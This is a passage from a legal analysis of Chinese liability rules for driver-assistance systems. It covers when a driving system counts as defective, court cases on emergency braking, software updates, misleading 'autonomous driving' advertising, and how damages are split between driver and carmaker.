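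This is a serious argument, but it depends on how much safer the systems are and how long liability would delay them, and Sun and Shen give figures for neither. It is also stronger against making carmakers pay for every crash than against product liability. A carmaker that had to pay for every crash might keep a system off the market even if that system prevented more crashes than it caused. Product liability requires a defect, so a carmaker pays less as its cars become safer. Courts could still find defects where there are none, and companies could hold back good systems because they cannot predict the judgments.

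Zhou shares the worry about innovation but reaches the opposite conclusion. Zhou thinks unclear rules had made the industry afraid to introduce more advanced functions, so a clear rule that makes carmakers pay for defects could speed up development. That is plausible, since insurers can price a known risk more easily than an unknown one. Zhou's argument is also a reason not to wait too long for a statute.

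Waiting has another drawback. The court wants to learn from cases before it makes firmer rules, but victims usually sue the driver. If few of them go on to sue the carmaker, courts will see few disputes about defective driving systems and will be slow to gain the experience they need. The joint-claim clause may help by bringing more carmakers into court.

### What carmakers have proposed

Several heads of car companies do not think existing law is enough. Four of them, as deputies to the National People's Congress, proposed changes at its annual session in March 2025, a year and a half before the Opinions. *智能网联汽车* (2025), a trade magazine under the industry ministry, collected the proposals.

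Feng Xingya, chairman of the state-owned carmaker GAC, wanted the Road Traffic Safety Law to define a "machine driver" (机器驾驶人). The magazine's editors saw this as a fundamental change in the relationship between people and cars. The machine would legally be the driver when the driver's seat is empty or the person in it is not driving. But a machine has no money and cannot buy insurance, so the legislature would still have to decide whether the carmaker, the owner or the operator pays.

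He Xiaopeng, the chairman of the electric-car company XPeng, asked for a revised traffic law that divides accident liability according to the level of automation. He said many buyers made little use of their cars' smart driving functions, partly because they could not tell who would be liable after a crash and worried about compensation. Zhu Huarong, the chairman of Changan, also wanted liability to depend on the level of automation, as well as on how the vehicle is used, so that a private car and a driverless delivery van could have different rules.

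Lei Jun focused on insurance. He proposed introducing special compulsory and commercial policies for autonomous vehicles by 2026 to protect drivers, passengers and pedestrians. This could close a gap in the ordinary compulsory policy, which does not cover people inside the insured car. He also asked for national rules on handling accidents and determining liability.

All four run companies that would benefit from faster approval and wider sales, so their support for clear rules is not surprising, but it is evidence against the idea that carmakers want the law left alone. The proposals would divide liability by level of automation, but they are less clear about who should pay at each level, which is the hardest point. Carmakers might accept liability at level 4 in exchange for a firm rule that drivers pay at level 2, which would suit them while nearly all the cars they sell are level 2.

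Wuhan's local regulation, also described in the magazine, is more specific. When the vehicle's side is liable, the owner or manager of an intelligent connected vehicle pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim doesn't have to wait for a dispute about software to end, but the owner or manager must have enough money or insurance to pay first, and must then win a technical case against the company that made the system.

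### The questions on which the views part

Supporters of all three views accept that a careless driver should pay something and that a producer should pay for a proven defect. They disagree on five questions:

1. What is a defect? When Pei let go of the wheel and the car stopped on the expressway, the system may have worked exactly as its engineers intended. Whether that makes the car safe or the design dangerous depends on what a court expects of a driving system.
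2. How should a driver and a carmaker share the loss? A court that puts most weight on the driver's duty to watch the road will give an inattentive driver a large share. A court that asks whether the carmaker could foresee the inattention may give the carmaker more.
3. Who must prove what? Existing law requires the victim to prove the defect. Ji would shift more of the burden to the party that holds the information.
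4. Can a victim reach the software supplier? Ji expects suppliers to share responsibility, but the vehicle article names only producers and sellers.
5. Who answers when nobody is driving? The rule that the driver remains responsible is no help with an empty driver's seat. Wuhan makes the owner or manager pay first, while Feng's "machine driver" would still need someone to pay for it.

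## When a driving system counts as defective

Article 46 of the Product Quality Law determines whether a stop like the one Pei's car made on the expressway counts as a defect. Under the article, a product is defective if it poses an unreasonable danger to people or other property. It is also defective if it fails a national or industry standard meant to protect health and safety.

### Unreasonable danger

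Any car can cause a fatal crash, so danger alone does not make a driving system defective. A system that brakes late for a deer on an unlit road may do no worse than an attentive human, but one that repeatedly steers towards the barrier where a motorway divides is more dangerous than any buyer would accept. Most disputes will fall between these examples. According to Dai and colleagues, where no safety standard applies, courts may ask how much safety a consumer could reasonably expect, judging this from the marketing, the manual, the disclaimers and the state of the technology.

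Poor quality is different from a defect. A system that does not overtake and leaves its owner behind a lorry for an hour performs badly, but it endangers nobody. The owner may have a claim under the sales contract.

The rules on defects apply only to products, which the China chapter of Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (Dai et al., 2026) describes as goods processed or manufactured for sale. A car plainly fits. The chapter reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court excluded generative AI because a chatbot has no specific purpose, cannot practically be tested against a quality standard, and does not normally produce high-risk output. This reasoning mostly supports treating a driving system as a product, because it has one purpose, engineers can test it on a track, and its mistakes can be fatal.

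The Hangzhou court also pointed out that the provider could not properly foresee or control what the tool produced. This reasoning also applies to cars to some extent, because engineers cannot predict every steering command of a system trained on examples. But a producer's liability for a defect does not depend on whether it foresaw the harm, so this reason alone should not exempt a car from the product liability rules.

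A defect must endanger people or *other* property, but a buyer can also claim for damage to the defective product itself. Article 19 of an interpretation that the Supreme People's Court issued in September 2024 allows this. The interpretation clarified which property damage a product claim covers, as Chambers notes. If a defective lane-keeping system steers a car into a wall, the owner can therefore include the car in the claim.

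### Design, manufacturing and warning defects

Lawyers usually sort defects into three types, although article 46 does not name them.

- A **manufacturing defect** makes one car differ from its own design. A worker mounts the front camera at a slight angle, for example, and that car reads the edge of the lane too late while every other car of the model works properly.
- A **design defect** is present in every car of the model. The engineers may have built the system to ignore stationary objects at high speed, to avoid false alarms, so that it drives into a lorry that has broken down in the lane.
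- A **warning defect** lies in what the producer tells people. The carmaker knows that its system does not detect the plastic barriers at roadworks, and fails to tell drivers.

Cars of the same model usually run identical software, so a programming mistake is normally a design defect and affects the whole fleet. A single judgment against a system could therefore matter to hundreds of thousands of owners, which gives the carmaker good reason to fight even a small claim.

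A manufacturing defect is the easiest kind to prove, because an expert can compare the car with the carmaker's own drawings. To prove a design defect, the claimant needs a different comparison, and the most convincing is usually a safer design that was available at a reasonable cost, such as a rival's system that recognises a broken-down lorry the car failed to recognise.

This comparison can be difficult, as in Pei's case. The car could perhaps have sounded a louder alarm, slowed more gently or moved to the hard shoulder. But a level 2 system may not be able to change lanes safely without a driver, and continuing at full speed with nobody holding the wheel would also be dangerous. The carmaker could argue that stopping was the least bad option. The claimant could reply that drivers are known to fall asleep or let go of the wheel, as the cases of Qiu and Duan show, and that engineers should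 have designed a better response than stopping in a live lane.

A handover to the driver one second before a crash can be a design defect or a warning defect. If the sensors had detected the obstacle five seconds earlier, the alarm came too late. If they had not, the claimant may argue that the system should have detected it, or should have driven more slowly when its sensor range was too short. A driver can do little in one second, so the formal return of control is weak evidence that the design was safe.

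### What the Opinions add for AI products

Sun Haoliang lists the factors for AI products as nature and use, capacity to learn, and user control. The Opinions do not rank these factors or explain whether each one counts for or against finding a defect.

The nature of a car favours a strict approach, since a mistake at motorway speed can kill people who never chose to use the system. Intended use also matters, so a system sold only for motorways is not defective merely because it drives badly through a village market, provided that this limit is made clear or the system does not switch on there.

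A driver can correct many of a system's mistakes, so a limitation that would be unacceptable in a robotaxi may be acceptable in a car with lane-keeping. This holds only if the driver knows a correction is needed and has time to make it. A useful test is whether an ordinary attentive driver could have prevented the particular crash after the system went wrong. If a court instead treated a steering wheel and a brake pedal as full control, it would excuse almost any failure of driver assistance.

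Capacity to learn is the hardest factor to apply. One could argue that the law should tolerate some unexpected behavior, because a system that learns will inevitably produce it. One could also argue that a company releasing a system it cannot fully predict should test it more thoroughly and monitor it more closely. The second argument fits liability without fault better, because the victim suffers the same harm whether or not the engineers could explain the behavior. It also fits how carmakers generally work, since they control most of the learning by collecting data from many cars, training a new version and sending it out.

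The surrounding text will not settle how broadly to read "unreasonable". The Supreme People's Court's basic principles call for an environment that encourages exploration and tolerates failure, but its judicial committee wanted AI developers to take more responsibility for safety, as 姜 reports. A judge could quote either in support of a broad or a narrow reading.

Judges could also confuse defectiveness with fault. Article 3 of the Opinions lists factors for deciding fault, including the precautions a developer took and whether better ones were technically possible. In a product case, the judge has to assess the car, which may be unsafe even if the carmaker took every sensible precaution. Evidence about the available technology is relevant to both defectiveness and fault, so a careless judge could end up asking the victim to prove negligence.

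### Two cases on emergency braking

Two decisions show how courts have applied the test so far. Both concern automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision. The same test applies to lane-keeping and similar functions, even though they work continuously and emergency braking intervenes only for a moment. Both decisions are now reference cases in the People's Court Case Database, so they may influence other judges.

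In the Huaihua case, (2021) Xiang 1202 Min Chu No 7684, a consumer in Hunan province bought an electric car relying on the merchant's statements about its emergency braking. In use, the system had substantial limitations and fell short of the marketing. According to the manual, the system only assisted the driver and could not replace them. The Hecheng District Court nevertheless held that the system did not provide the safety a consumer could reasonably expect. Dai and colleagues report that the court considered this an unreasonable danger and therefore found the car defective.

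The Taizhou Intermediate People's Court in Jiangsu province reached the opposite result in (2023) Su 12 Min Zhong No 1090. The court found that the emergency braking could not detect certain targets in specific scenarios, but the producer had clearly warned consumers of this risk in the user manual. It held that clearly disclosed technical limits were not an unreasonable danger, and that the product was not defective.

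Dai and colleagues conclude that courts tend to be cautious about consumers' expectations and may not treat clearly disclosed limits as defects. This fits the Taizhou case better than the Huaihua case, where the carmaker's side lost even though the manual also contained a disclaimer.

The content of the two manuals offers a better explanation. The Taizhou manual described what the system could not detect, while the Huaihua manual stated that drivers remained responsible. Drivers who read that the system may miss a stationary trailer at night know when to take extra care, but they can't learn when it will fail from a statement that it is no substitute for a driver.

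The cases also differ in how the systems were marketed. The Huaihua buyer relied on specific promises that the system did not meet, while Dai and colleagues mention no such promises in the Taizhou case. A court can hardly hold a consumer to a manual's cautious wording if the seller advertised the system differently, particularly since most people see the advertising before they pay and the manual afterwards.

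Two cases are too few to establish a firm rule, and the judges might simply have disagreed. Dai and colleagues mention no collision in either case, so the decisions offer little guidance on proving that a limitation caused a crash.

The reasoning in Taizhou has a weakness that will matter more when a crash injures a stranger, such as a pedestrian, who has not read the manual. If disclosure to the buyer always kept a system from counting as defective, a carmaker could reduce its liability to the public by adding warnings to the manual. The best answer to this objection is that a warned driver watches more carefully, which also protects pedestrians, but this is true only to the extent that drivers read and follow the warnings. Pei was driving a borrowed car and may never have opened its manual.

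Disclosing a limit should not automatically defeat a claim that the system was defective. A sentence in the manual is a poor substitute for removing a danger that the carmaker could have removed cheaply. But if nobody yet knew how to remove it, a specific and prominent warning may be all that a consumer could reasonably expect. Dai and colleagues' summary of the Taizhou decision does not show that the court had to choose between a warning and a better design.

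### What the national standard will change

The two courts had to work out what consumers expect partly because no safety standard covered the point. A standard for driver assistance, GB 47955-2026, was issued in June 2026, according to 刘, and will take effect in January 2027. It covers only systems that control both steering and speed, so it does not apply to emergency braking on its own.

The draft technical requirements that the industry ministry published for comment in September 2025 required the system to check whether the driver's hands were on the wheel and eyes on the road, to warn a driver who was not paying attention, and to record data. Rules of this kind require carmakers to plan for inattention, which makes it harder to argue that the driver alone is responsible for a lapse in attention.

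The standard helps victims mainly by making a defect simpler to argue. Suppose it requires a warning within a certain number of seconds after the driver looks away, and tests show that the car takes twice as long. The car is then defective under the second part of article 46, without any debate over what a reasonable consumer expects. The victim must still prove that the late warning contributed to the crash. If the driver was watching the road throughout and the steering failed, the breach is irrelevant to the claim.

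Whether a car that meets the standard can still be defective is more controversial. Read literally, article 46 defines a defect as failure to meet the standard wherever one exists, so a carmaker with a valid test certificate would have a complete defence. Carmakers can argue for this reading that they need to know in advance what the law requires, and that the experts who write a standard understand braking distances better than a judge does.

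The other reading, which treats the standard as a minimum, has better support in the statute. Article 26 of the same law requires products to be free of unreasonable danger and also to meet any existing safety standard, which would make little sense if meeting the standard were enough. This reading also has a practical basis, because a standard can cover only the situations its drafters anticipated, and a system may pass every test and still fail to recognise an overturned lorry.

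A sensible compromise is to count compliance with the standard as evidence only on the points the standard tests. If the standard sets a time limit for a warning and the car meets it, a claimant should need strong evidence to show that the warning came too late. If the standard contains no test for overturned lorries, the certificate is almost no evidence of how the car handles them. Courts should still consider advertising when a car complies, because a car can pass every test for driver assistance while its seller persuades buyers that it can drive itself.

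The standard will not apply directly to cars that producers put on the market before it takes effect. Courts will judge those cars, of which there are already a great many, by the general test of unreasonable danger. A claimant could still cite the standard as evidence of what was technically possible. That evidence would be fairly persuasive for a car sold in late 2026, when the final text was public, and much weaker for one sold in 2021.

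Automated driving does not yet have a mandatory safety standard in force. The industry ministry released a draft on 12 February 2026, with a planned effective date of 1 July 2027, according to Caixin. The ministry had already permitted trial operation of two level 3 models in December 2025. Until the standard takes effect, a court deciding whether such a car is defective will have to rely mainly on what people can reasonably expect of it. Those expectations can be high when the manufacturer has told the person in the car to stop watching the road.

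### The producer's defences and software updates

A producer can escape liability for a defect in three situations under article 41 of the Product Quality Law, and it has to prove them:

1. It never put the product into circulation.
2. The defect did not exist when it put the product into circulation.
3. Scientific and technical knowledge at that time was not sufficient to discover the defect.

The first defence will seldom help a carmaker. It might cover a prototype taken from a test site, but it should not cover an unfinished function that the company releases to customers as a "beta" version, because they use it on public roads.

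The defence that the defect arose later is more useful. For example, a repair shop might replace a windscreen and leave the camera behind it misaligned, though the car was sound when it left the factory. The same applies when an owner fits a device to defeat the driver-monitoring system, although a claimant might argue that a system was badly designed from the start if a cheap accessory can defeat it.

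Software updates are a problem because the law treats a product as finished when it leaves the factory. Suppose a carmaker sells a car in March 2027 and in September 2028 sends it a new software version that is slower to recognise motorcycles. A month later, the car hits one. On a literal reading of the law, the carmaker could prove that the defect did not exist when the car entered circulation.

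That result would be hard to defend, because the carmaker wrote the update, chose when to release it and installed it remotely, often with little involvement from the owner. A court could avoid it by treating the update as putting the product into circulation again, which would move the relevant date to September 2028. A carmaker might object that a free update is not "manufactured for sale", but the better reply is that the product is the car, which the producer has changed.

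If a court rejected that reply, the motorcyclist would have to prove fault by showing that the company had tested the update carelessly. The choice of date could therefore decide the case, but the Opinions do not specify which date applies, at least not in the provisions on vehicles.

The third defence, often called the development risk defence, depends on what anybody could have known at the time. A company therefore cannot rely on its own ignorance if published research or a competitor's tests had already revealed the problem. For a part such as a brake seal, what could have been known is a fairly clear question about materials. The defence is more awkward to apply to a trained driving system, because engineers know that the system will sometimes fail in unusual scenes but do not know which ones.

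A driving system might mistake a lorry with a picture of a road on its rear doors for open road. The carmaker would argue that nobody could have discovered this failure, since no company can test every image a camera might capture. The victim would answer that failures of this general type were well known, and that the carmaker accepted the risk when it sold the system. If courts always accept the carmaker's argument, the defence could remove liability for many of the accidents specific to AI, but if they always accept the victim's, it would have almost no effect for such systems.

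Courts could instead ask whether the simulations, test methods and fleet data available at the time would have revealed the failure. This test follows the wording of article 41 and rewards companies for looking for failures. It also requires courts to investigate what was technically possible in the industry on a particular date, which the carmaker will know much more about than the victim.

Updates also limit the development risk defence. If each new version counts as newly in circulation, the carmaker is judged by the knowledge available when it released that version. A flaw that nobody could have discovered in 2027 may be common knowledge by the time the company releases its 2029 version, and the company can no longer use the defence if that version still has the flaw.

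Even if a defence succeeds, the carmaker still has duties after the sale under article 1206 of the Civil Code, and it is liable for the additional harm if it warns customers or recalls the car too late. The problem with the lorry with the painted doors may be undiscoverable before the first crash, but the carmaker can hardly claim that by the fifth, because connected cars send data back to the company and it may learn of a failure within hours.

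Remote updates also make faults cheaper to fix. A carmaker that can correct a fault overnight has less reason to delay than one that must bring every car into a workshop. The update may then become evidence that a safer design was possible by the date it was released, though it does not prove that the design was possible when the car was sold.

### Misleading advertising

The advertising clause responds to a practice that 央视新闻 describes, in which some businesses advertise cars that only have driver assistance as "autonomous", and consumers are then less attentive. 刘 adds two vaguer labels that could cause trouble, "high-level smart driving" (高阶智驾) and "quasi-L3" (准L3). "Quasi-L3" is especially doubtful because the legal difference between level 2 and level 3 is whether the driver must keep watching the road, which leaves no level in between.

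In March 2025, before the Opinions, a crash killed three college students and raised questions about advertising that presented cars as able to drive themselves, according to SpaceDaily. The government then warned leading carmakers that it would enforce safety rules more strictly. Fang Jianzhong, a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, expects the advertising rule to limit the use of terms such as "autonomous driving" and give the public a clearer idea of what the technology can do.

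What consumers can recover under the statutes behind the clause depends mainly on what the business knew and whether anyone was hurt:

| Situation | Main legal basis | Possible recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not match what the seller promised | Contract rules of the Civil Code | Repair, a lower price or, in serious cases, return of the car |
| The seller deceived the consumer | Article 55 of the Consumer Protection Law, first paragraph | Compensation for the loss, plus three times the price |
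| A business knowingly sold a defective product, and somebody died or suffered serious harm to health | Article 55, second paragraph, and article 1207 of the Civil Code | Compensation, plus punitive damages of up to twice the loss under article 55 |

The fraud remedy is three times the price, so a buyer who paid 200,000 yuan for a car could receive 600,000 yuan, even if the car never had an accident. But a carmaker that sold the driving functions as a separate package for 20,000 yuan would argue that the deception concerned only the package, which would reduce the remedy to 60,000 yuan. That argument seems reasonable if the buyer would have bought the car anyway.

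Fraud is also difficult to prove. The Supreme People's Court's interpretation of the Civil Procedure Law requires proof that excludes reasonable doubt, a higher standard than for ordinary civil facts. A salesperson's written statement to a customer that the car needs no supervision is good evidence. A slogan such as "let the car do the work" may be misleading without being clearly fraudulent.

Under 2024 rules implementing the Consumer Protection Law, flaws in labels, manuals or promotional material are not fraud if they neither affect the quality of the product nor mislead consumers, as Dai and colleagues explain. This exception would cover a brochure that misnames a camera, but not a claim that a level 2 car is autonomous, because that claim misleads people about the need to supervise the car. The rules also deny punitive damages to people who seek compensation fraudulently.

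According to 刘新源, the Opinions expressly mention punitive damages for sellers who use AI to impersonate celebrities, if this amounts to fraud. The vehicle clause mentions only "civil liability". A carmaker's argument that the drafters left punitive damages out on purpose would not be very convincing, because the clause refers to the Consumer Protection Law as a whole, and a court opinion could not remove a remedy that the legislature created.

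Advertising matters beyond the buyer's own claim because it affects whether the warnings were adequate. Suppose a car's manual correctly tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but a promotional film shows someone eating with both hands while driving the same car. The film undermines that warning. A court that follows the Huaihua decision would consider both and could find that the car was less safe than the carmaker had led consumers to expect.

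A pedestrian can use this argument even though the advertising clause protects only consumers. The pedestrian would bring a product defect claim and present the film as evidence that the warning failed. Whether this driver had seen the film should not be decisive, since the reasonable expectations test concerns what consumers in general could expect. But the pedestrian must still show that the defect caused the crash, and the causal link is weak if the driver knew that the car needed supervision.

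Carmakers can respond by warning whoever is driving, including someone who has borrowed the car. A short test before the first use, a clear message each time the system starts and an alarm when the driver looks away are all more effective than a paragraph in a manual. These measures would strengthen the carmaker's case that its warnings were adequate, but they would not make up for an alarm that comes too late for the driver to act on.

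## Dividing the damages between driver and carmaker

When a defective driving system and an inattentive driver together cause a crash, the court must decide how much the carmaker and the driver each pay. The division matters most to a victim when the driver has no money. The joint-claim clause in the Opinions refers judges to article 1172 of the Civil Code, a general rule for people who contribute separately to the same harm.

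### How article 1172 works

Article 1172, which 安 quotes in full, takes a judge through four steps:

1. There must be separate wrongs. The carmaker released faulty software and the driver later picked up a phone, and neither knew what the other was doing. If they had acted together, article 1168 would make each liable for the whole loss.
2. The wrongs must cause the same harm. A pedestrian's broken leg is one harm, because nobody can say which part of the fracture came from the software and which from the phone.
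3. If the court can determine how responsible each party is, each pays a corresponding share.
4. If the court cannot determine this, they pay equal shares.

The difficult part is setting each side's share. The court weighs how serious each side's fault was and how much it contributed to the accident. In *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单* (2026), a discussion in the newspaper Legal Weekly, Tian Yongwei, a vice-president of the Inner Mongolia lawyers' association, says the most common level 2 accident is caused by both the driver and the system. For example, the driver lets go of the wheel and falls asleep, and the system fails to sound its alarm.

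It makes more sense to divide damages by how much the defect and the driver's conduct each contributed to the crash than by comparing fault. A carmaker is liable for a defect even if it was careful, so a judge who weighed only fault could give a careful carmaker a share of zero, which would defeat the purpose of product liability. A driver who glanced at the navigation screen for a second contributed less than one who was watching a film. A system that missed a pedestrian in plain view for six seconds contributed more than one that reacted slightly late to a child running out from behind a van.

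In the Huzhou electric bicycle case, the courts found both a design defect and a warning defect but held the producer liable for only 20% of the damages. 沈 reports no calculation behind that figure, so it is a poor guide for cars. A carmaker whose lane-keeping system steered wrongly should probably expect to bear a larger share, because the system does some of the steering, whereas an electric bicycle's rider does all of it.

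The police finding is a poor guide to how damages should be divided between driver and carmaker. Tian Zhipeng, a former senior prosecutor in Beijing, told Legal Weekly that at level 2 the driver always gets the fine and the licence points, even if the system ran the red light. A finding that the driver is fully responsible may therefore include something the software did. A judge who used that 100% to divide the damages would make the driver pay for the defect, a mistake the Huzhou courts avoided.

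The court divides the damages equally when it knows that both parties contributed but cannot determine how much each contributed. This fallback does not help a claimant who has failed to prove a defect, because the carmaker is then not liable at all. It gives a carmaker that believes its share is 20% a strong reason to explain the crash in detail, since it could otherwise have to pay 50%, while a carmaker that expects a share of 80% would pay less if the proportions stayed unclear.

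### Why the carmaker does not owe everything

The clause does not use 连带责任, the legal term for joint and several liability, though some press coverage suggested that driver and carmaker are jointly liable for the whole loss. A subheading in a report from the state broadcaster, *事关辅助驾驶，最高法最新明确* (2026), said that victims can require the driver, the producer and the seller to bear liability "together" (共同担责). In everyday Chinese this may only mean that each of them pays something, but a reader could easily take it to mean joint and several liability.

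The clause allows a victim to claim against the driver and the producer or seller at the same time (同时请求). The victim can then bring one lawsuit instead of two, but the clause does not make either defendant responsible for the other's share. When a CCTV News (央视新闻) interviewer described the three parties as paying together, Shen Weixing answered that each pays according to its own responsibility. Tian Yongwei also said that both sides pay, each its own part (各赔各的).

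The Civil Code also provides a strong argument against joint and several liability. Under article 178, such liability arises only if a law provides for it or the parties have agreed to it. A court opinion is neither a law nor an agreement. Where the legislature wanted joint and several liability for car accidents, it said so in the Code. Article 1215, which 沈 reproduces, makes a car thief jointly and severally liable with whoever was using the stolen car at the time of the crash. No article does the same for a careless driver and a carmaker.

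Under article 1203, the producer and the seller are liable for the same defect, so the seller does not add a third share. If the defect accounts for 40% of the loss, the victim can collect that 40% from the carmaker or the dealer, but not from both. The broadcaster's report also blurred this by changing the clause's "producer *or* seller" to "producer, seller".

### Article 1171 and the "other provisions"

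Article 1171 makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss only if each wrong alone would have been enough to cause all of it. In a 2011 Chengdu case, two vehicles hit the same man one after the other and drove off, and then a third ran over him and its driver stopped. The court held the third driver liable for the whole loss because each vehicle could have killed the man by itself.

Most crashes involving driver assistance do not fit this pattern. If the driver is reading a message and the system misses a pedestrian, neither failure would normally have been enough to cause the crash on its own, because either an attentive driver or a working system would have braked. This is a typical case for article 1172.

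The fairest way to test whether one party's wrong was enough to cause the crash is to assume that the other party did everything right. If the carmaker had done everything right, the pedestrian would have been safe even though the driver was reading a phone, so the driver's wrong was not enough by itself. A victim could correctly object that reading a phone is enough to cause a fatal crash in an ordinary car, but the driver was not in an ordinary car.

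Article 1171 would apply in rarer cases. For example, a software fault might make a car accelerate too hard for any driver to stop it in time, just as the driver mistakes the accelerator for the brake. Either error alone would have made the car hit a pedestrian, so the victim could collect the whole loss from the carmaker.

The joint-claim clause refers to article 1172 "and other provisions" (等规定), which is open to argument. On the narrowest reading, the extra words cover the articles on which any such claim depends, such as article 1165 for the driver's fault and article 1202 for the defect. They may also cover article 1171 in the rare cases where it fits. Under a road accident interpretation from the same court, judges must already take this approach when several vehicles injure one person, choosing between articles 1170, 1171 and 1172 according to the facts.

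A victim's lawyer might go further and rely on the word "combine" (结合), which the clause uses for the defect and the driver's fault. The court's 2003 interpretation on personal injury made each wrongdoer liable for all the damages if their wrongs combined "directly", but only for a share if they combined "indirectly". A system's failure to detect a pedestrian and a driver's inattention could well count as a direct combination. But the court deleted that rule when it revised the interpretation in 2020, and one ambiguous word is weak evidence that it meant to restore it.

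A mixed result is also possible. Suppose the driver noticed the pedestrian too late to avoid a collision, but a braking defect made the injuries worse because the car hit at 50 km/h instead of 30. The court's 2023 interpretation on environmental harm covers a similar problem among polluters. A polluter whose conduct was enough to cause all the damage is liable for all of it, and is jointly and severally liable with the others for the part they also caused. A judge could apply the same approach to a car crash, although the interpretation does not cover traffic accidents.

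If lower courts read "other provisions" differently, the Supreme People's Court could settle the matter with a reference case or through its internal answer service.

### A worked example

Suppose a car with driver assistance hits a pedestrian who is crossing on a green light. The driver was looking at a phone, and a defect kept the system from detecting the pedestrian. The pedestrian was not at fault and suffers a loss of 1,000,000 yuan. The driver owns the car and has no commercial insurance and no money.

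The compulsory insurer pays first. In September 2020 the regulator set the limit at 200,000 yuan, made up of 180,000 for death and disability, 18,000 for medical costs and 2,000 for property. If a pedestrian's losses total 1 million yuan and exhaust all three amounts, 800,000 yuan remains to be divided between the driver and the carmaker.

Some drivers illegally drive without even the compulsory policy. The person who should have bought it then owes the victim what it would have paid, but in this example that person is the penniless driver. The last column of the table assumes that the court then divides the full 1,000,000 yuan.

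| How the court divides the loss | Driver owes | Carmaker owes | Victim receives with the compulsory policy | Victim receives with no insurance at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 60%, carmaker 40% | 480,000 | 320,000 | 520,000 | 400,000 |
| Equal shares | 400,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 | 500,000 |
| Joint and several liability | Up to 800,000 | Up to 800,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

(All amounts are in yuan. The columns for the driver and the carmaker assume that the compulsory insurer has paid.)

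With a 60/40 division, the pedestrian fails to recover 480,000 yuan, nearly half of the loss. Equal shares reduce the shortfall to 400,000 yuan, so when the driver has no money, the victim may be better off if nobody can determine the proportions. Under joint and several liability, the pedestrian recovers everything. The carmaker pays 800,000 yuan and gains a right of recourse against the driver for 480,000 yuan, which is worthless in practice because the driver cannot pay.

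The example deducts the insurance money before dividing the rest, which reduces the carmaker's 40% share from 400,000 yuan to 320,000. A victim could object that the compulsory policy covers the people who use the car, not the company that made it. If the court instead counted the 200,000 yuan only towards the driver's share, the driver and the carmaker would owe 400,000 each, and the pedestrian would receive 600,000 from the insurer and carmaker together rather than 520,000. Article 1213 favours deducting first, because the compulsory insurer pays before anyone else on the vehicle's side. But that article was written for a vehicle's owner and user, and the Opinions do not say whether a carmaker should benefit from it.

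The figures also change if the pedestrian was partly at fault, for example by crossing on a red light. The compulsory insurer would still pay its 200,000 yuan. If the court then reduced the remainder by 20% to 640,000 yuan, the driver would owe 384,000 and the carmaker 256,000. If the driver had no money, the pedestrian would receive 456,000 yuan in total.

### Does suing both help most when the driver cannot pay?

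The worked example supports the drafters' claim that suing both the driver and the carmaker matters most when the driver cannot pay. A pedestrian who sued only a driver with no money would receive just the 200,000 yuan from the compulsory insurer. Also suing the carmaker would add 320,000 yuan if liability were divided 60/40 between driver and carmaker.

If the driver had a commercial policy for 1,000,000 yuan, the two insurers could cover the whole loss. Adding the carmaker would then bring the pedestrian no more money but would lead to a technical dispute about software. The commentary is therefore right about which victims gain most, though the driver's share still goes unpaid.

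Suing both the driver and the carmaker could be a disadvantage for the victim if the driver has good insurance. Under article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law, the vehicle's side owes a blameless pedestrian the full loss. If the pedestrian sues only the driver, the driver and the insurers may have to pay all of it and then pursue the carmaker themselves. If the pedestrian sues both and the court applies article 1172, the driver owes 480,000 yuan instead of 800,000, and the pedestrian has to collect the other 320,000 from the carmaker. In a similar case in Huzhou, the rider owed only 80% of the damages even though the pedestrian bore no responsibility.

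Courts could avoid this by keeping the driver liable to the pedestrian for all the damages and using article 1172 only to decide what the carmaker owes. Shenzhen's regulation on intelligent connected vehicles is similar. As 沈 explains, the driver compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from the producer or seller if the vehicle was defective. This approach fits the commentary's two-step method quite well, but it fits the joint-claim clause less well because under article 1172 each party owes its own share from the start.

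None of this makes the carmaker pay the driver's share. Whether it should depends on who ought to bear the risk that the driver has no money. The case for joint and several liability is that the pedestrian did nothing wrong, while the carmaker sold a defective car without which the crash would not have happened. The carmaker can also spread the cost over all its customers, which an injured pedestrian cannot do.

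The argument against joint and several liability is that a carmaker with a 10% share could have to pay the other 90% for a driver who was drunk or asleep. Since most drivers have less money than a carmaker, victims would usually collect from the company, which would in effect insure every careless driver of its cars. The Supreme People's Court's own principles also favour dividing liability, as they call for a reasonable division of responsibility among the developers, providers and users of AI.

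Several liability is the better reading of the present law, even though the result is harsh for some victims. The legislature could change the rule when it revises the Road Traffic Safety Law. It could also keep the rule and raise the compulsory insurance limit, which would better protect the victims of drivers who cannot pay, whether or not the car had a defect.

### Claiming the whole loss from the producer

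A pedestrian might try to avoid article 1172 by suing only the carmaker and demanding the full amount under articles 1202 and 1203. This argument has some force because a producer is liable for the damage its defect causes, and without the defect the pedestrian would have suffered no damage. The producer's three defences under the Product Quality Law do not include someone else's carelessness.

沈 comes close to accepting this argument. 沈 concludes from the Huzhou judgment and the road accident interpretation that a victim may choose to sue either the producer or the driver, or may ask the court to hold both jointly and severally liable. The Huzhou judgment only weakly supports joint and several liability. The courts treated the two wrongs as separate acts without a common plan, and 沈 does not report that either defendant had to cover the other's share. A victim's right to choose whom to sue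 also does not establish a right to collect the full damages from that defendant.

Tian Yongwei takes a different view, telling Legal Weekly that a victim can claim directly from the carmaker or dealer if a fault in the car, rather than the way someone drove it, caused the crash. Examples he gives are a car failing to brake when it should or failing to recognise an obstacle. If the driver was also at fault, each side pays its share.

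Tian's distinction fits the Civil Code better. Article 1203 lets the victim claim against either the producer or the seller, but it does not mention a careless driver. A carmaker sued alone would argue that the driver was using a phone, and the court would probably limit the award to the carmaker's share under article 1172.

Proving the driver's fault could therefore save the carmaker a lot of money. In the worked example, it reduces what the carmaker owes from 800,000 yuan to 320,000. If the driver has no money, the pedestrian can end up defending the driver, because the carmaker would owe everything that insurance does not cover if even an attentive person could not have prevented the crash. 刘 points out that a carmaker is not excused merely because the driver was using driver assistance. By the same logic, the driver should not bear a share of the liability merely for having switched it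 on. The carmaker should have to show what the driver did wrong and how it contributed to the crash.

### When the driver is the one claiming

Drivers injured in their own cars have fewer ways to claim than the people they injure. Suppose a lane-keeping system steers into a barrier while the driver is looking at a phone, and the driver's medical costs and lost income come to 500,000 yuan. The compulsory policy does not cover the car's own driver, and the joint-claim clause is only for people who claim against the driver. But the driver can still use the defect clause, which is open to any party harmed in the accident.

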